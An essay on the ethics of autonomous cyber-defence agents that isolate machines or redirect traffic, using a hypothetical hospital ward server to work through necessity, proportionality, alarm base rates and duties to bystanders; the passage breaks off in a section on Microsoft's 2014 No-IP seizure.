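# Ethical limits on autonomous cyber-defence agents that isolate systems or redirect traffic

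## How an automated defender isolates systems and redirects traffic

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that monitors a computer network, chooses defensive actions and carries them out without a person approving each step. Its most forceful actions are isolation, which cuts a machine, network segment or customer off from some or all communication, and redirection, which sends traffic somewhere other than its intended destination. Both can stop an intruder within seconds, but they can also interrupt legitimate users of the same machines and connections, who usually learn of the decision when something stops working. The ethics of these agents largely concerns how they may affect those users when acting against an attacker.

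The case for letting software act alone rests on speed and a shortage of experts. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, a book chapter introducing the field, adds that sophisticated malware may begin by degrading or faking the link to the remote centre where the human defenders work, leaving a system that depends on them with no defence. Kott describes most present tools as watchers that inspect traffic and raise alerts. Some also drop a suspicious connection or quarantine a file, but they leave people to plan the response. A watcher's mistake wastes an analyst's time, but an autonomous agent carries out its own response, so its mistakes can cut off somebody's connection.

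### The actions and their costs

If a laptop in an accounts office starts probing other machines on the network, an automated defender can isolate it by changing the network's rules to block all traffic to and from it. The experimental defender in *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) does this on a cloud platform by changing the machine's security group, the set of rules that determines which machines may exchange traffic. Isolation deprives the intruder of a foothold, but it also leaves the accountant without the laptop until someone restores it. If the isolated machine is a server, everyone who relies on it loses the service. The same defender can also reboot a machine, which clears malicious code that exists only in memory but logs out anyone using the machine.

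An agent can also block traffic between whole segments, which are groups of machines behind a common boundary. A factory, for example, might keep its office computers in one segment and its production machinery in another. If malware spreads through the office computers, the agent can block traffic between the two segments. Work inside each segment continues, but orders no longer reach the production line, so production workers may be left idle even though their machines are not infected.

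A tenant is a customer whose systems share a provider's infrastructure with those of other customers. If a machine rented by one tenant, a small law firm, begins sending out attacks and the provider's agent suspends the firm's whole account, the firm loses its website, mail and files, even though the attacker may have compromised only one of its twenty machines. The firm's clients, who have no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it, lose access to the firm. Suspending the whole account is useful because the agent does not need to know which machine the attacker controls.

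Redirection is generally less disruptive than isolation, but its harms are harder to see. When an attacker floods an online shop with junk requests, the agent can route all the shop's incoming traffic through a filtering centre, which discards requests that appear to be part of the attack and forwards the rest. The shop stays open, but its customers wait slightly longer and the filter blocks some of them by mistake. The centre's operator also handles traffic intended for the shop, which reduces customers' privacy even when every page loads.

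A sinkhole is a harmless server that receives traffic meant for another machine. Malware often gets its commands from a server that it finds by domain name, and the agent can change the network's address lookup so that the name leads to the sinkhole instead. The attacker loses contact with the infected machines, and the defender gets a list of them. If a legitimate website uses the same name, its visitors are also sent to the sinkhole, and the site's owner sees only that they have stopped coming.

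The last destination is a decoy, a fake system that exists for intruders to attack. Du and Kiekintveld's defender can set up an imitation remote-login service with weak passwords, or plant a fake program that seems to offer an intruder higher privileges. A decoy has little effect on ordinary users if it only receives visitors who find it themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to put such traps where no legitimate user would go. The risk to users rises when an agent redirects live traffic into the decoy, because a legitimate user mistaken for an intruder will then type a real password into a fake system. Decoys also fail against some attackers. Du and Kiekintveld used two scripted attackers. One withdraws at the first suspicious sign, so a simple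 decoy protects the machine. The other carries on towards valuable targets and has to be contained by other means.

An agent can also collect more detailed logs from a machine without affecting its users, or it can wait. Waiting does no harm if the alarm is a false positive, meaning it was triggered by harmless activity, but it may be the most harmful option if the intrusion is real.

### A ward server in a shared cloud

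In a hypothetical case, a hospital rents servers from a cloud provider and shares the infrastructure with other tenants. Nurses on one ward use one of these servers to read medication charts. One night, that server starts connecting to machines it has never contacted before, and the number of alerts about it rises. The provider's autonomous agent has four options.

The defender can isolate the server, which would cut off any intruder but also leave the ward without its charts. It can suspend the hospital's whole tenancy in case an intruder has already moved to the hospital's other machines, but this would also take down appointments, laboratory results and everything else the hospital keeps there. It can send the server's traffic through a filter, which would probably let the nurses keep using their charts but would probably not remove an intruder who imitates normal traffic. Or it can keep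 monitoring without intervening, and risk that an intruder encrypts the records or reaches the neighbouring tenants.

The patients and the other tenants have no say in these decisions. They are third parties, meaning people or organisations affected by a defensive action who are neither the attacker nor the owner of the defended system. How much each option would hurt them depends on quantities the agent has to estimate, such as the chance that the intrusion is real and the length of the outage.

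That first estimate is difficult because the defender never observes whether a machine is compromised. It sees only counts of alerts, whether machines are up, and whether anything has touched a trap. In the intrusion that Du and Kiekintveld trace, the break-in produces a single alert that looks like every other malformed request that morning. Later, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan (a survey of which services a machine offers) that the defender cannot tell from an attacker's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a session that overlaps with the intruder's in the logs. The ward server's odd connections could likewise come from an intruder or a new backup schedule.

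### One pass through the decision loop

A NATO research group that began work in 2016 produced the most detailed public template for an autonomous cyber-defence agent. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018; second release dated September 2019) divides the agent into five functions. A reference architecture specifies which parts an agent should have and what passes between them, but leaves open how to program each part.

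*Sensing and world-state identification* comes first. Sensors collect data about the environment and the agent itself, and an identifier compares the present state with patterns the agent has learned. On the ward server, new connections and rising alerts might match the pattern of an intruder moving through a network. A match triggers the later steps, so if the backup job caused the activity, the agent will plan a response to an intruder that does not exist.

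*Planning and action selection* has two stages. A planner proposes one or more plans, using the agent's repertoire of possible responses and its knowledge of what each one does. A separate selector then checks the plans against the agent's goals and the constraints on execution, removes steps that do not fit, and adds preparatory or precautionary ones. For example, it could add a first step to a plan to isolate the ward server, such as sending the current medication charts to the ward's printer. The selector is the obvious place for a moral limit, since goals and constraints enter there. But Kott also allows for emergencies in which the agent has no time to deliberate and falls back on fast "condition-action" rules, which trigger a set action when a given pattern appears. The agent then does not weigh side effects, so any limit that matters in an emergency has to be in the fast rules too.

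In *collaboration and negotiation*, the agent shares its conclusions with other agents or a command centre and works towards a consistent answer. The hospital's own software, for example, might have information about the backup. However, malware monitoring these exchanges may detect the agent, and the agent has to work alone where the enemy watches or disrupts the channel.

*Action execution* carries out the plan in order while two monitors run alongside it. One checks whether each step has finished, and any status other than "done" triggers an adjustment. The other tracks the effects on the environment. If isolating the server also cut off communication from a patient's bedside device, this second monitor could detect this, provided someone had given the agent a sensor for it.

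In *learning and knowledge improvement*, the agent uses its experience to inform later decisions. What it learns depends on what it records. If isolating a system ends an intrusion but delays a patient's medicine, the agent will count the isolation as a success unless it also records the delay.

The design assumed a military vehicle, vessel or drone that often has poor contact with its command. Kott and colleagues concede that the agent's actions cannot, in general, be guaranteed to preserve the data and services of the friendly computer. They weigh the risk of breaking that computer against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing, and they allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides. This restriction matters morally because the force that deploys the agent on a military vehicle also owns the computer it may break. A cloud provider's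 agent acts on machines that its customers use and their patients or clients depend on. The same loop could therefore be used in the hospital case, but restricting destructive actions to the agent's own computer would not confine the harm to the agent's operator.

### Playbooks, trained policies and language models

The architecture does not specify what kind of program makes the choice. The oldest kind is the playbook, a fixed set of instructions that people write in advance. For example, a playbook might isolate any server that raises more than ten alerts in a minute. Anyone can read a playbook before it runs and predict what it will do. But this rule would also isolate the ward server if it raised that many alerts, unless the playbook's writers had made an exception for ward servers.

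In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action and is usually stored in a neural network. Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender this way. It reads the state of the network every five seconds and chooses whether to isolate, reboot, monitor, deceive or do nothing, for a hundred rounds that last about eight minutes in total. The reward falls when the attacker makes progress or the defender disrupts users, for example by isolating a machine with active sessions. The software receives only the total reward. Nobody writes a rule that it should spare a busy server, so any restraint it shows comes from training, and people cannot read that restraint in the policy as they could in a playbook.

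A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, to plan its actions. It takes in alerts, logs and written instructions as text, and acts by calling tools, such as a command that changes a firewall. It can therefore use information that playbooks and trained policies have no input for, such as a maintenance notice about tonight's backup. However, its limits are also text, which the model has to interpret, and some of the other text it reads, such as log entries, may come from the attacker. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre accordingly covers both threats to such systems and risks from their own behaviour.

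The three kinds can work together, as when a language model sorts the alerts and a playbook isolates the machine. To predict what an agent will do to bystanders, people need to examine the component that makes the final choice.

### Deployment by late 2026

Research agents still run mostly in artificial networks. In an earlier joint report with the Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged reinforcement learning to be the leading approach. It considered the approach's capabilities rudimentary beside the complexity of real networks, and operational use years away. Du and Kiekintveld have since trained a defender for three days on one graphics processor, and it incurred roughly half the losses of two standard learning methods. The test used eight machines, simulated users and scripted attackers that did not adapt to the defender.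 The "operational network" in their paper's title is an emulation that runs real software but has no real users who could be locked out. Even moving a policy between artificial settings is difficult. The developers of CybORG, a widely used simulator, saw a success rate of only 66 per cent when they moved policies from the simulator to its matching emulation.

Commercial products already act on live networks, though with a narrower range of actions. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption contains the affected device and the user accounts on it as soon as it detects an attack directed by human intruders. Microsoft defines containing a device as blocking all communication to and from it. A related action suspends a compromised account. Staff can reverse either action after investigating. In one incident Microsoft describes, attackers tried to encrypt machines across a network about half an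 hour after their activity began. The software had already contained the account they were using, and the machines it protected were not encrypted. The attackers returned the same day with other stolen accounts and failed again. This description comes from the vendor, and vendors choose which incidents to publish, but it does show that such software has cut off accounts during a real attack.

Microsoft is also extending automatic actions to outside platforms, such as the login service Okta and Amazon's cloud, AWS, in a preview release. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports finer-grained containment for critical machines, based on each machine's role. A ward server is an obvious candidate, if someone has told the software what the server is for.

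Governments are further behind. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the UK's Cyber Shield as a programme to build detection, analysis and response by AI agents. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, confirmed that a blueprint existed. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the plan is to have the system running within five years, with healthcare among the sectors it covers. In November the programme was still being built. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC provides the core platform and the data, and industry builds the defensive tools. The review also covers Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in government code and found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. That work may have moved faster partly because finding a flaw in code does not disconnect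 anyone.

Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, supports the plan but warns that in medical systems the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself. *One does not simply defend agentically* (Chismon, 2026), by the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, raises a similar worry, observing that an attacker's problems are mostly technical while a defender's are political, because a defender has to live with whatever it breaks. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC advises organisations to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first, which often means using software that only advises a person. ITPro also quotes Chismon as saying that there is no way yet to prove that an action which looks low-risk really is. One of his examples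 is proof that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. For the ward server, that would mean knowing every device and department that reads from it before the agent cuts it off.

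## When isolation is necessary and proportionate

A limit on an agent is operational if it protects only the party that sets it, and that party can waive it. A limit is ethical if it protects someone else, who still has a claim to that protection if the owner changes their mind. For example, an online shop might configure its agent never to disconnect the payment server during a sale. This rule protects the shop's revenue, so the owner can drop it whenever an intrusion looks worse than losing a day's takings. A hospital might configure its agent never to disconnect the server that holds a ward's medication charts. This rule would look much the same in a settings file, but the hospital's finance director cannot drop it to save money, because the hospital owes it to the patients.

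Some rules protect an organisation from its own losses and others protect outsiders from being wronged, and the size of the loss does not determine which kind a rule is. A cloud provider that cuts off a tenant for ten minutes to spare itself some trouble wrongs the tenant slightly, even though a shop that risks a million pounds of its own money on an outage wrongs nobody. In practice, few losses fall on only one party, since a shop's revenue also pays its staff, so many rules do both.

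Suppose the provider in the hospital case forbids its agent to keep any customer's server offline for more than fifteen minutes. The rule saves the provider money, because its contracts require it to pay compensation for longer outages, and it also limits how long a ward can be without its charts. The provider can waive its own interest in the rule by choosing to pay the compensation. That compensation may cover everything it owes for a server that holds only old test data, but the rule still applies to the ward server because the patients' interest remains. Their interest can lapse only if the facts change, for example if the nurses have printed the current charts and no longer depend on the server.

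The hospital itself cannot waive its duty to its patients, but it may judge that a short outage serves them better than stolen or encrypted records would. That judgement is about how to meet the duty, so the hospital has to defend it in terms of the patients' interests. In their 2014 chapter *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser assume that network owners may carry out most defensive operations on their own networks if they break no law and no agreement with customers or users. They add that even a defence confined to the owner's network can raise ethical issues, for example by blocking users from communicating with people outside it.

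### Denning's six principles

Denning and Strawser define active cyber defence as direct action against a specific threat to destroy it, nullify it or make it less effective. Encryption and backups are passive because they protect against many possible threats without acting against a particular one. A firewall that permanently closes an unused entry point is also passive, but it becomes part of an active defence when a detector picks up hostile traffic and changes the firewall's rules to block it. Isolation and redirection are therefore active defences, even though they don't "hack back" into the attacker's machines.

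*Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense* (Denning, 2013) takes the same broad view and proposes six legal and ethical principles for such actions: authority, third-party immunity, necessity, proportionality, human involvement and civil liberties. Authority concerns who may carry out the defence, third-party immunity concerns people who have no part in the attack, and human involvement concerns how much of the decision people keep for themselves. On civil liberties, Denning's chapter with Strawser connects blocking with free speech, since a block may also stop lawful traffic, and connects collecting information about a threat with privacy.

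Lists like this are typical of the field. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, observe that writers on cybersecurity ethics commonly work from mid-level principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, rather than from a single moral theory. This lets people who disagree about theory agree on a rule, but it gives them no way to rank two principles that conflict. An agent authorised to act on its operator's own network still needs a way to decide whether to isolate a particular server. Necessity and proportionality bear most directly on that decision.

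### Two separate tests

An action is necessary if no less harmful action would stop the threat, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. The agent checks the first condition by comparing isolation with its other options, and the second by weighing the harm isolation would do to people against the harm it would spare them.

Suppose an intruder is using the ward server to generate cryptocurrency and has hidden the program so well that only disconnecting the server would stop it tonight. Isolation is therefore necessary, but it is disproportionate because the ward would lose its charts to save the hospital a little electricity and computing time. Now suppose the intruder is about to encrypt the records but sends every command from a single outside address. Disconnecting the server would be proportionate, since losing the records would be far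 worse than an outage, but it would be unnecessary because the agent could block that address and leave the nurses connected.

Denning and Strawser introduce a weaker form of necessity, which requires that the harm actually help to block the attack. They classify other harm as punishment or something else, not as defence. interface's *Active Cyber Defense Toward Operational Norms*, a think-tank paper that offers nine norms for governments, likewise begins by requiring that an operation respond to malicious activity rather than seek retribution. An agent could meet this requirement and still disconnect a whole server when blocking one address would have been enough. But Denning and Strawser also prefer defences that leave legitimate functions running, and they recommend disabling the traffic and software involved in an attack rather than whole systems. Together these preferences come close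 to the stricter definition.

Denning and Strawser's main example is a large redirection carried out in April 2011 against Coreflood, a network of over two million infected computers that criminals used to steal passwords and financial information. The FBI and the US Department of Justice worked with a non-profit organisation, the Internet Systems Consortium. A court order allowed the consortium to replace the criminals' command servers with its own and the government to take over the domain names. When an infected computer requested instructions, the new servers sent a command to stop the malware. The malware restarted after each reboot and received the same command. Denning and Strawser report that the computers otherwise kept working normally. The government did not try to delete the malware, partly because deletion might have damaged the computers in unforeseen ways. Since the stop command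 was enough to end the thefts, deletion without the owners' consent would also have failed the test of necessity. The FBI instead gave the computers' addresses to internet providers so that they could notify their customers.

Denning and Strawser illustrate proportionality with a foreign plane that photographs a country's territory in peacetime. The country may escort the plane to an airfield but may not shoot it down. They expect cyber defences to pass this test easily in many cases, because a defender can often delete hostile packets or divert them to a log file without harming anyone. Even if a defence shuts down an innocent person's computer, they argue, the harm is usually brief, affects property rather than bodies, and can be compensated. These reasons apply well to a laptop but not to a hospital ward's server, where a short outage could delay medicine and compensation could come too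 late. Denning and Strawser make an exception for hospital life support and power grids for much the same reason.

### How much an alarm proves

Both tests assume that there is a threat to stop. An agent has only alarms to go on, and an accurate detector can still produce mostly false ones. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 machines, of which 10 are compromised. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the compromised machines and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the healthy ones. On average, the results would be:

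| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Healthy | 50 | 9,940 | 9,990 |
| Total | 59.5 | 9,940.5 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59.5 flagged machines are compromised, or about 16 per cent. An agent that isolates a machine on every alarm would therefore cut off about five healthy machines for each compromised one. The detector is reasonably good, since its alarm raises the probability of compromise from 0.1 per cent to 16 per cent. But healthy machines outnumber compromised ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the compromised machines do.

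Detecting every compromised machine would raise the share of flagged machines that are compromised only to about 17 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of healthy machines instead of 0.5 per cent, almost half of the flagged machines would be compromised. If an outbreak had already compromised 100 of the 10,000 machines, the original detector's alarms would be right about 66 per cent of the time. An alarm that doesn't justify isolation in an ordinary week can therefore justify it during an outbreak.

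Air defence has a version of this problem. Under Operation Noble Eagle, which began on 11 September 2001, American pilots may shoot down hostile aircraft over the United States. Denning and Strawser write that most incidents turn out not to be hostile. By the time of their chapter, pilots had intercepted and escorted many planes but had shot down none.

### The threshold for isolation

How probable an intrusion has to be before isolation is proportionate depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised, *H* the harm that isolating it would avert if it is, and *C* the harm that isolating it would cause. If the agent leaves the machine connected, the expected avoidable harm is *p* times *H*, because the intrusion is real only with probability *p*. If the agent isolates it, people bear *C* whether there was an intruder or not. Isolation therefore does less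 expected harm when

*pH* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*H*.

In the hospital case, let *H* be 100 arbitrary units. Isolating the ward server does 40 units of harm because the nurses lose the charts, so the probability of a real attack must be above 40 per cent to justify it. Isolating an office laptop does 1 unit of harm, so the probability need only be above 1 per cent. An alarm that indicates a 16 per cent probability of attack therefore justifies isolating the laptop but not the ward server.

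These figures also show that cutting off five healthy machines for each compromised one is acceptable if the machines are laptops but not if they are ward servers. Isolating the 59.5 flagged machines would avert 950 units of harm in either case, but it would cause 59.5 units if they were all laptops and 2,380 if they were all ward servers.

More evidence could bring the ward server over its threshold. The agent would need a further sign that is about three and a half times as likely to appear with an intruder as without one to raise the probability of an intruder from 16 per cent to 40 per cent. The sign also has to be independent of the first alarm. If a backup job set off the detector once, it will probably do so again, so a second alarm from the same detector may add almost no evidence.

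The threshold of 0.4 applies only if the agent's sole alternative is to leave the server alone. Suppose it can also filter the server's traffic, which does 5 units of harm to the ward through delays and wrongly blocked requests but averts 50 of the 100 units of harm an intruder would cause. Filtering is better than leaving the server alone once *p* exceeds 0.1. If there is an intruder, isolation averts 50 units more than filtering, but it does 35 units more harm to the ward whether or not there is one, so it is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 0.7. At a probability of 0.5, the agent should choose the filter, even though isolation would be better than leaving the server alone.

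This comparison also addresses a gap in the definition of necessity, which leaves unclear whether an alternative that stops only some intruders, like the filter, "would do". If an alternative had to be as effective as isolation to count, isolation would be necessary nearly every time, but if it only had to help a little, isolation would almost never be necessary. Weighing the extra harm that isolation averts against the extra harm it causes avoids both results, although it makes necessity depend on the same estimates as proportionality.

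### What the formula assumes

The formula adds up harms, so it needs a common scale for harms to different people. In the hospital case, most of *C* falls on the ward's patients, while much of *H* may fall on neighbouring tenants whose data the intruder could reach. The formula lets a benefit to the tenants cancel a harm to the patients, even though the patients gain nothing in exchange. It also treats forty trivial delays as equal to one serious injury if both total 40 units. Denning and Strawser would object because they hold that different kinds of harm call for different moral restrictions, with far looser restrictions on damaging property than on hurting people. A designer could exclude physical harm from the sum and give it a separate limit, but there would no longer be one simple threshold.

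Denning and Strawser allow a state to impose foreseen harm on innocent people if the harm it prevents "exceeds and is proportionate to" the harm it imposes. On a natural reading, preventing only slightly more harm than it imposes is not enough. If isolation had to prevent at least twice the harm it caused, the ward server's threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and the laptop's from 0.01 to 0.02. The right multiple depends on how strong a claim the patients have against anyone who harms them to help others, which the formula does not measure.

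The agent's probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that about 40 per cent of the machines to which it assigns a probability of 0.4 really are compromised. The simplest mistake is to treat the detector's catch rate of 95 per cent as the probability that a flagged machine is compromised. An agent that did this would isolate the ward server on the first alarm, because 95 per cent is well above the threshold of 0.4, even though the true probability was 16 per cent. An attacker can also set off alarms on purpose, which makes each alarm weaker evidence of a real intrusion.

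A detector can be well calibrated across all 10,000 machines and still be badly wrong about a few of them. Ward servers may behave oddly at shift changes, for example, and the detector might wrongly flag 2 per cent of the healthy ones rather than 0.5 per cent. If ward servers are compromised no more often than other machines, an alarm about a ward server would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. The operator would struggle to notice this, because staff usually investigate the machines the agent flags and seldom look for intruders on the rest. Patients on those wards would bear more than their share of the mistaken outages.

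The case for isolation also depends on whether it would work. *H* is the harm that isolation would avert, which may be much less than the harm the intruder could do. If the intruder has already copied the patient records, disconnecting the server will not undo the theft. If isolation has only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the intruder, *H* falls from 100 to 50 and the ward server's threshold rises to 0.8. If the chance is below 40 per cent, isolation does more harm than it can be expected to avert, even when the agent is certain of the intrusion. Intruders can return by other routes, and the attackers Microsoft described did so the same day, using different stolen passwords.

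Whoever estimates *H* strongly influences the result. If a vendor put it at 10,000 units, a one-in-250 chance of compromise would be enough to disconnect the ward. A very large figure is sometimes right, as in Kott's example of criminals who take control of a car at high speed, where the passengers may die. But a defender usually understands how an attack would harm its own organisation better than how an outage would harm a ward, and vendors have a commercial reason to describe attacks as catastrophic. The parties that set *H* and *C* should therefore have to show where their numbers come from.

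### The risk of inaction

An agent that leaves a machine connected also puts other people's interests at risk. Kott would weigh that risk against the chance that the agent breaks the computer it defends, though he admits that this answer is not fully comforting. In the formula, *pH* is the expected harm from doing nothing. Suppose an alarm that indicates a 16 per cent chance of intrusion went off on 100 separate ward servers. If the agent left them all connected, about 16 intrusions would go ahead and do 1,600 units of harm. Isolating all 100 would do 4,000 units, so leaving them connected is the better policy, but about 16 hospitals would still have intruders that the agent could have shut out.

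Many people think it worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. On this view, the ward's patients have a stronger complaint if the agent cuts off their charts than if an intruder does, which is a good reason to set the threshold for isolation above *C*/*H*. That reason is weaker for a provider that has promised to protect its customers than for a stranger, because the provider would break its promise by failing to intervene. The view also gives little guidance when both choices could harm the patients, since the intruder may encrypt the same charts that isolation would cut off.

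Denning and Strawser hold that a defender cannot morally justify an active defence if it cannot estimate the harms that defence would cause. The rule rightly stops an agent from treating an unknown harm as zero. An agent that does not know which bedside devices read from the ward server, for example, has no basis for setting *C* at 40. But a defender may be equally unable to estimate the harm of leaving an intruder alone, and a strict ban on acting under uncertainty would then always favour inaction, however dangerous. Denning and Strawser treat inaction as a moral choice in another setting, where they point out that an organisation that does not share information about threats leaves other networks exposed to harm it could have helped them avoid.

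An agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty before deciding whether to isolate a system. Suppose it could check the hospital's backup schedule and learn within five minutes whether the ward server's odd connections are harmless, and that a real intruder would do 10 units of harm in that time. If the probability of an intruder is 16 per cent, isolating the server at once does 40 units of harm, and leaving it alone does an expected 16. Using the filter does an expected 13, of which 5 come from the filter itself and 8 from the harm it would fail to prevent. Checking first, and isolating the server only if there is an intruder, reduces the expected harm to 8. But if an intruder could do all the damage within those five minutes, isolating the server afterwards would prevent none of it, and checking first would be no better than leaving the server alone.

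## What is owed to users and tenants who are not attackers

Even when isolating the ward server reduces the total harm, the hospital's patients could reasonably ask why they should be harmed to protect somebody else's data. Third-party immunity is the principle that people with no part in an attack have a claim against anyone who would harm them to defend others from it. Denning includes it among six principles for active defence, and interface proposes that governments should keep their measures as limited as possible and avoid targeting third parties, especially supply chains and critical infrastructure.

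### The argument for immunity

The argument runs as follows:

1. People who have no part in an attack have a claim against anyone who would harm them to protect someone else.
2. Isolation and redirection can harm such people.
3. Isolation and redirection therefore need a justification that answers this claim, and a net benefit is not enough by itself.

Henschke (2022), in *Cybersecurity, Critical Infrastructure, and Ethics*, writes that calling something a right places the burden of argument on whoever would infringe it, so the patients do not have to show why they should keep access to their charts. But most rights can be overridden. Henschke's example is a government that restricts free movement after a hurricane so that emergency vehicles can get through. An agent might likewise have a good enough reason to disconnect a hospital ward.

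A provider might dispute the second premise by arguing that disconnecting a customer only withdraws a service rather than doing harm. This is plausible when a free photo-sharing site closes with a month's notice, but much less so for the ward. It gave up its paper charts because it relied on the server, so a sudden disconnection leaves patients worse off than if the provider had never offered the service. Henschke also reports the philosopher Merten Reglitz's argument that free internet access is a universal moral right, partly because people now need it to exercise other rights, such as free speech. If Reglitz is right, an agent that cuts a household off from the internet directly infringes a right, whatever the household was using the connection for, though his argument gives little support to the claim of someone who loses access to only one shop.

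*The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons* (Himma, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what could justify such an infringement. Himma imagines an attacker who stands on an absent neighbour's land and throws petrol bombs at a house with a child inside. If the child's parent can stop the attack only by entering the neighbour's land, nearly everyone would allow the trespass. Himma draws from this case a "Necessity Principle" with four conditions. Infringing an innocent person's right must be reasonably likely to achieve a great moral good, that good must be significantly more valuable than the interest the right protects, there must be no other way to achieve it, and the person who acts must otherwise properly respect the innocent person's rights.

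Himma's comparison is stricter than ordinary proportionality because it requires the good to be significantly greater than the harm. The requirement of respect also matters for an agent, which could partly meet it by warning the ward that the charts are about to become unavailable and telling staff how to restore access to the server. A warning takes the defender very little effort and lets the nurses switch to paper records.

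Himma adds that people may act on a moral principle only if they have adequate reason to believe that its conditions hold. He concludes that private victims may not normally trace an attack by entering other people's machines, since a competent attacker works through several hijacked machines and the trace will probably fail. *Targeting the innocent* (Himma, 2004) applies the same reasoning against aggressive countermeasures, because the victim usually cannot predict how these will affect innocent people. These conclusions apply only partly to isolation. A cloud provider knows its own network far better than a victim knows a stranger's computer, and disconnecting a machine can stop an attack, whereas tracing can only identify the attacker. But the provider may still not know which bedside devices read from the ward server.

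### Harm as a side effect

A defender may reply that it is targeting the intruder and that the nurses lose their charts only as a side effect. The traditional doctrine of double effect, which Denning and Strawser take from just war theory, permits foreseen harm to innocent people if the harm is unintended, proportionate to the good achieved, and not the means of achieving it. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute the doctrine, and they assume only that some narrow version of it is true.

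One way to apply the doctrine is to ask whether the plan would still work if it did not harm innocent people. Isolating the ward server would still work, because it would cut off the intruder even if the nurses had already printed every chart. But if a provider blocks a law firm's clients from its website to press the firm into cleaning up its machines, the plan works only because the clients suffer, so the doctrine forbids it however small the inconvenience. Designers have to make this check themselves when they choose the agent's actions and goals, because a policy trained on a single total reward does not separately record which harms were means and which were side effects.

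The patients still have a claim despite this reply, because the doctrine itself requires proportionality. Denning and Strawser compare cyber defence with Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and so exposes people below to falling debris. They consider this risk acceptable because it is small and Iron Dome protects many more people from much greater harm, and they hold that the nationality of the people at risk is irrelevant. But Iron Dome also protects the people under the debris from rockets. An agent that disconnects the ward to protect a neighbouring tenant offers the patients no similar protection, so its operator would find the risk harder to justify to them.

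### Consent by contract

Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a tenant whose machines endanger others. A tenant that signed such a contract has less reason to complain when it is suspended, particularly since the same clause protects it from other tenants. This is a good argument for isolating a compromised server, because every tenant benefits from a rule that allows it.

But the hospital can give up only its own claims. Its patients signed nothing with the cloud provider, and most could not name it. Agreeing to a general clause also does not mean agreeing to every use of it. A hospital that accepted suspension "to protect other customers" may have assumed that an engineer would confirm an attack and telephone first. It would have reason to object if software disconnected it over an alarm that was probably false. Standard terms also leave little room for bargaining, so the hospital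 may have signed only because every provider offers much the same clause.

More specific consent would carry more weight. The provider could ask the hospital to specify which servers the agent may isolate at once, which ones it may only filter traffic to, and whom it must call about the rest. The hospital can judge this better than the provider because it knows what each server is for. The patients would still not have consented, but the choices would reflect the judgement of an organisation that owes them a duty.

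Sometimes a defender can only infer what the people affected would have wanted. In the Coreflood operation, the owners of the infected computers had not agreed to the command that stopped the malware. Denning and Strawser point out that they had not agreed to the malware either, and argue that any user would prefer to have it stopped. That inference is safe because the command helped the people whose computers it affected and did them almost no harm. A defender could not assume the same agreement from a patient who is due an injection in ten minutes and has nothing to gain from another company's security.

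### Blameless owners of dangerous machines

An infected machine can attack others through no fault of its owner. Himma distinguishes "innocent attackers" from innocent bystanders. If someone who is insane and not responsible for his actions attacks a stranger, the stranger may use proportionate force in self-defence, but may not use force against a bystander on the same terms. Himma thinks hijacked machines appear to count as innocent attackers. So if the ward server is attacking a neighbouring tenant, the hospital cannot defeat the case for isolating the server just by proving that it did nothing wrong.

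Unlike the infected server, the nurses and patients are not part of the attack. If a bus driver faints and the bus heads towards a crowd, someone may have to force it off the road, but they have to consider the passengers' injuries separately because the passengers are not attacking anybody. The hospital's clean machines are in the same position as the passengers. Suspending the whole tenancy because one server is infected treats all of them as attackers, and the provider would need Himma's stricter justification for each service it takes down.

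A designer could reflect the difference in the threshold for isolation. Suppose that isolating the ward server causes 40 units of harm, of which 5 fall on the hospital as its user, in staff time and paperwork, and 35 on the patients. If harm to the patients counts double because they are bystanders, the weighted harm is 75 units. If isolation would avert 100 units of harm from an intrusion, the probability of an intrusion would have to exceed 75 per cent to justify it, compared with 40 per cent when all harm counts equally. The doubling is arbitrary, since "significantly greater" does not give a number, but without a number the agent would weigh harm to bystanders the same as harm to anyone else.

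### The No-IP seizure

In 2014 Microsoft tried to redirect a criminal network's traffic without affecting legitimate users, but it cut off a great many of them. No-IP, run by Vitalwerks Internet Solutions, provided dynamic DNS, which keeps a fixed name pointing to a computer whose numeric address changes. Legitimate users relied on it to reach their own websites and devices, and criminals used it to control infected computers. The malware network accounted for more than 7.4 million Windows infections, according to Krebs on Security (2014). eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* reported that, according to Microsoft, No-IP hosted 93 per cent of the domains the network used.

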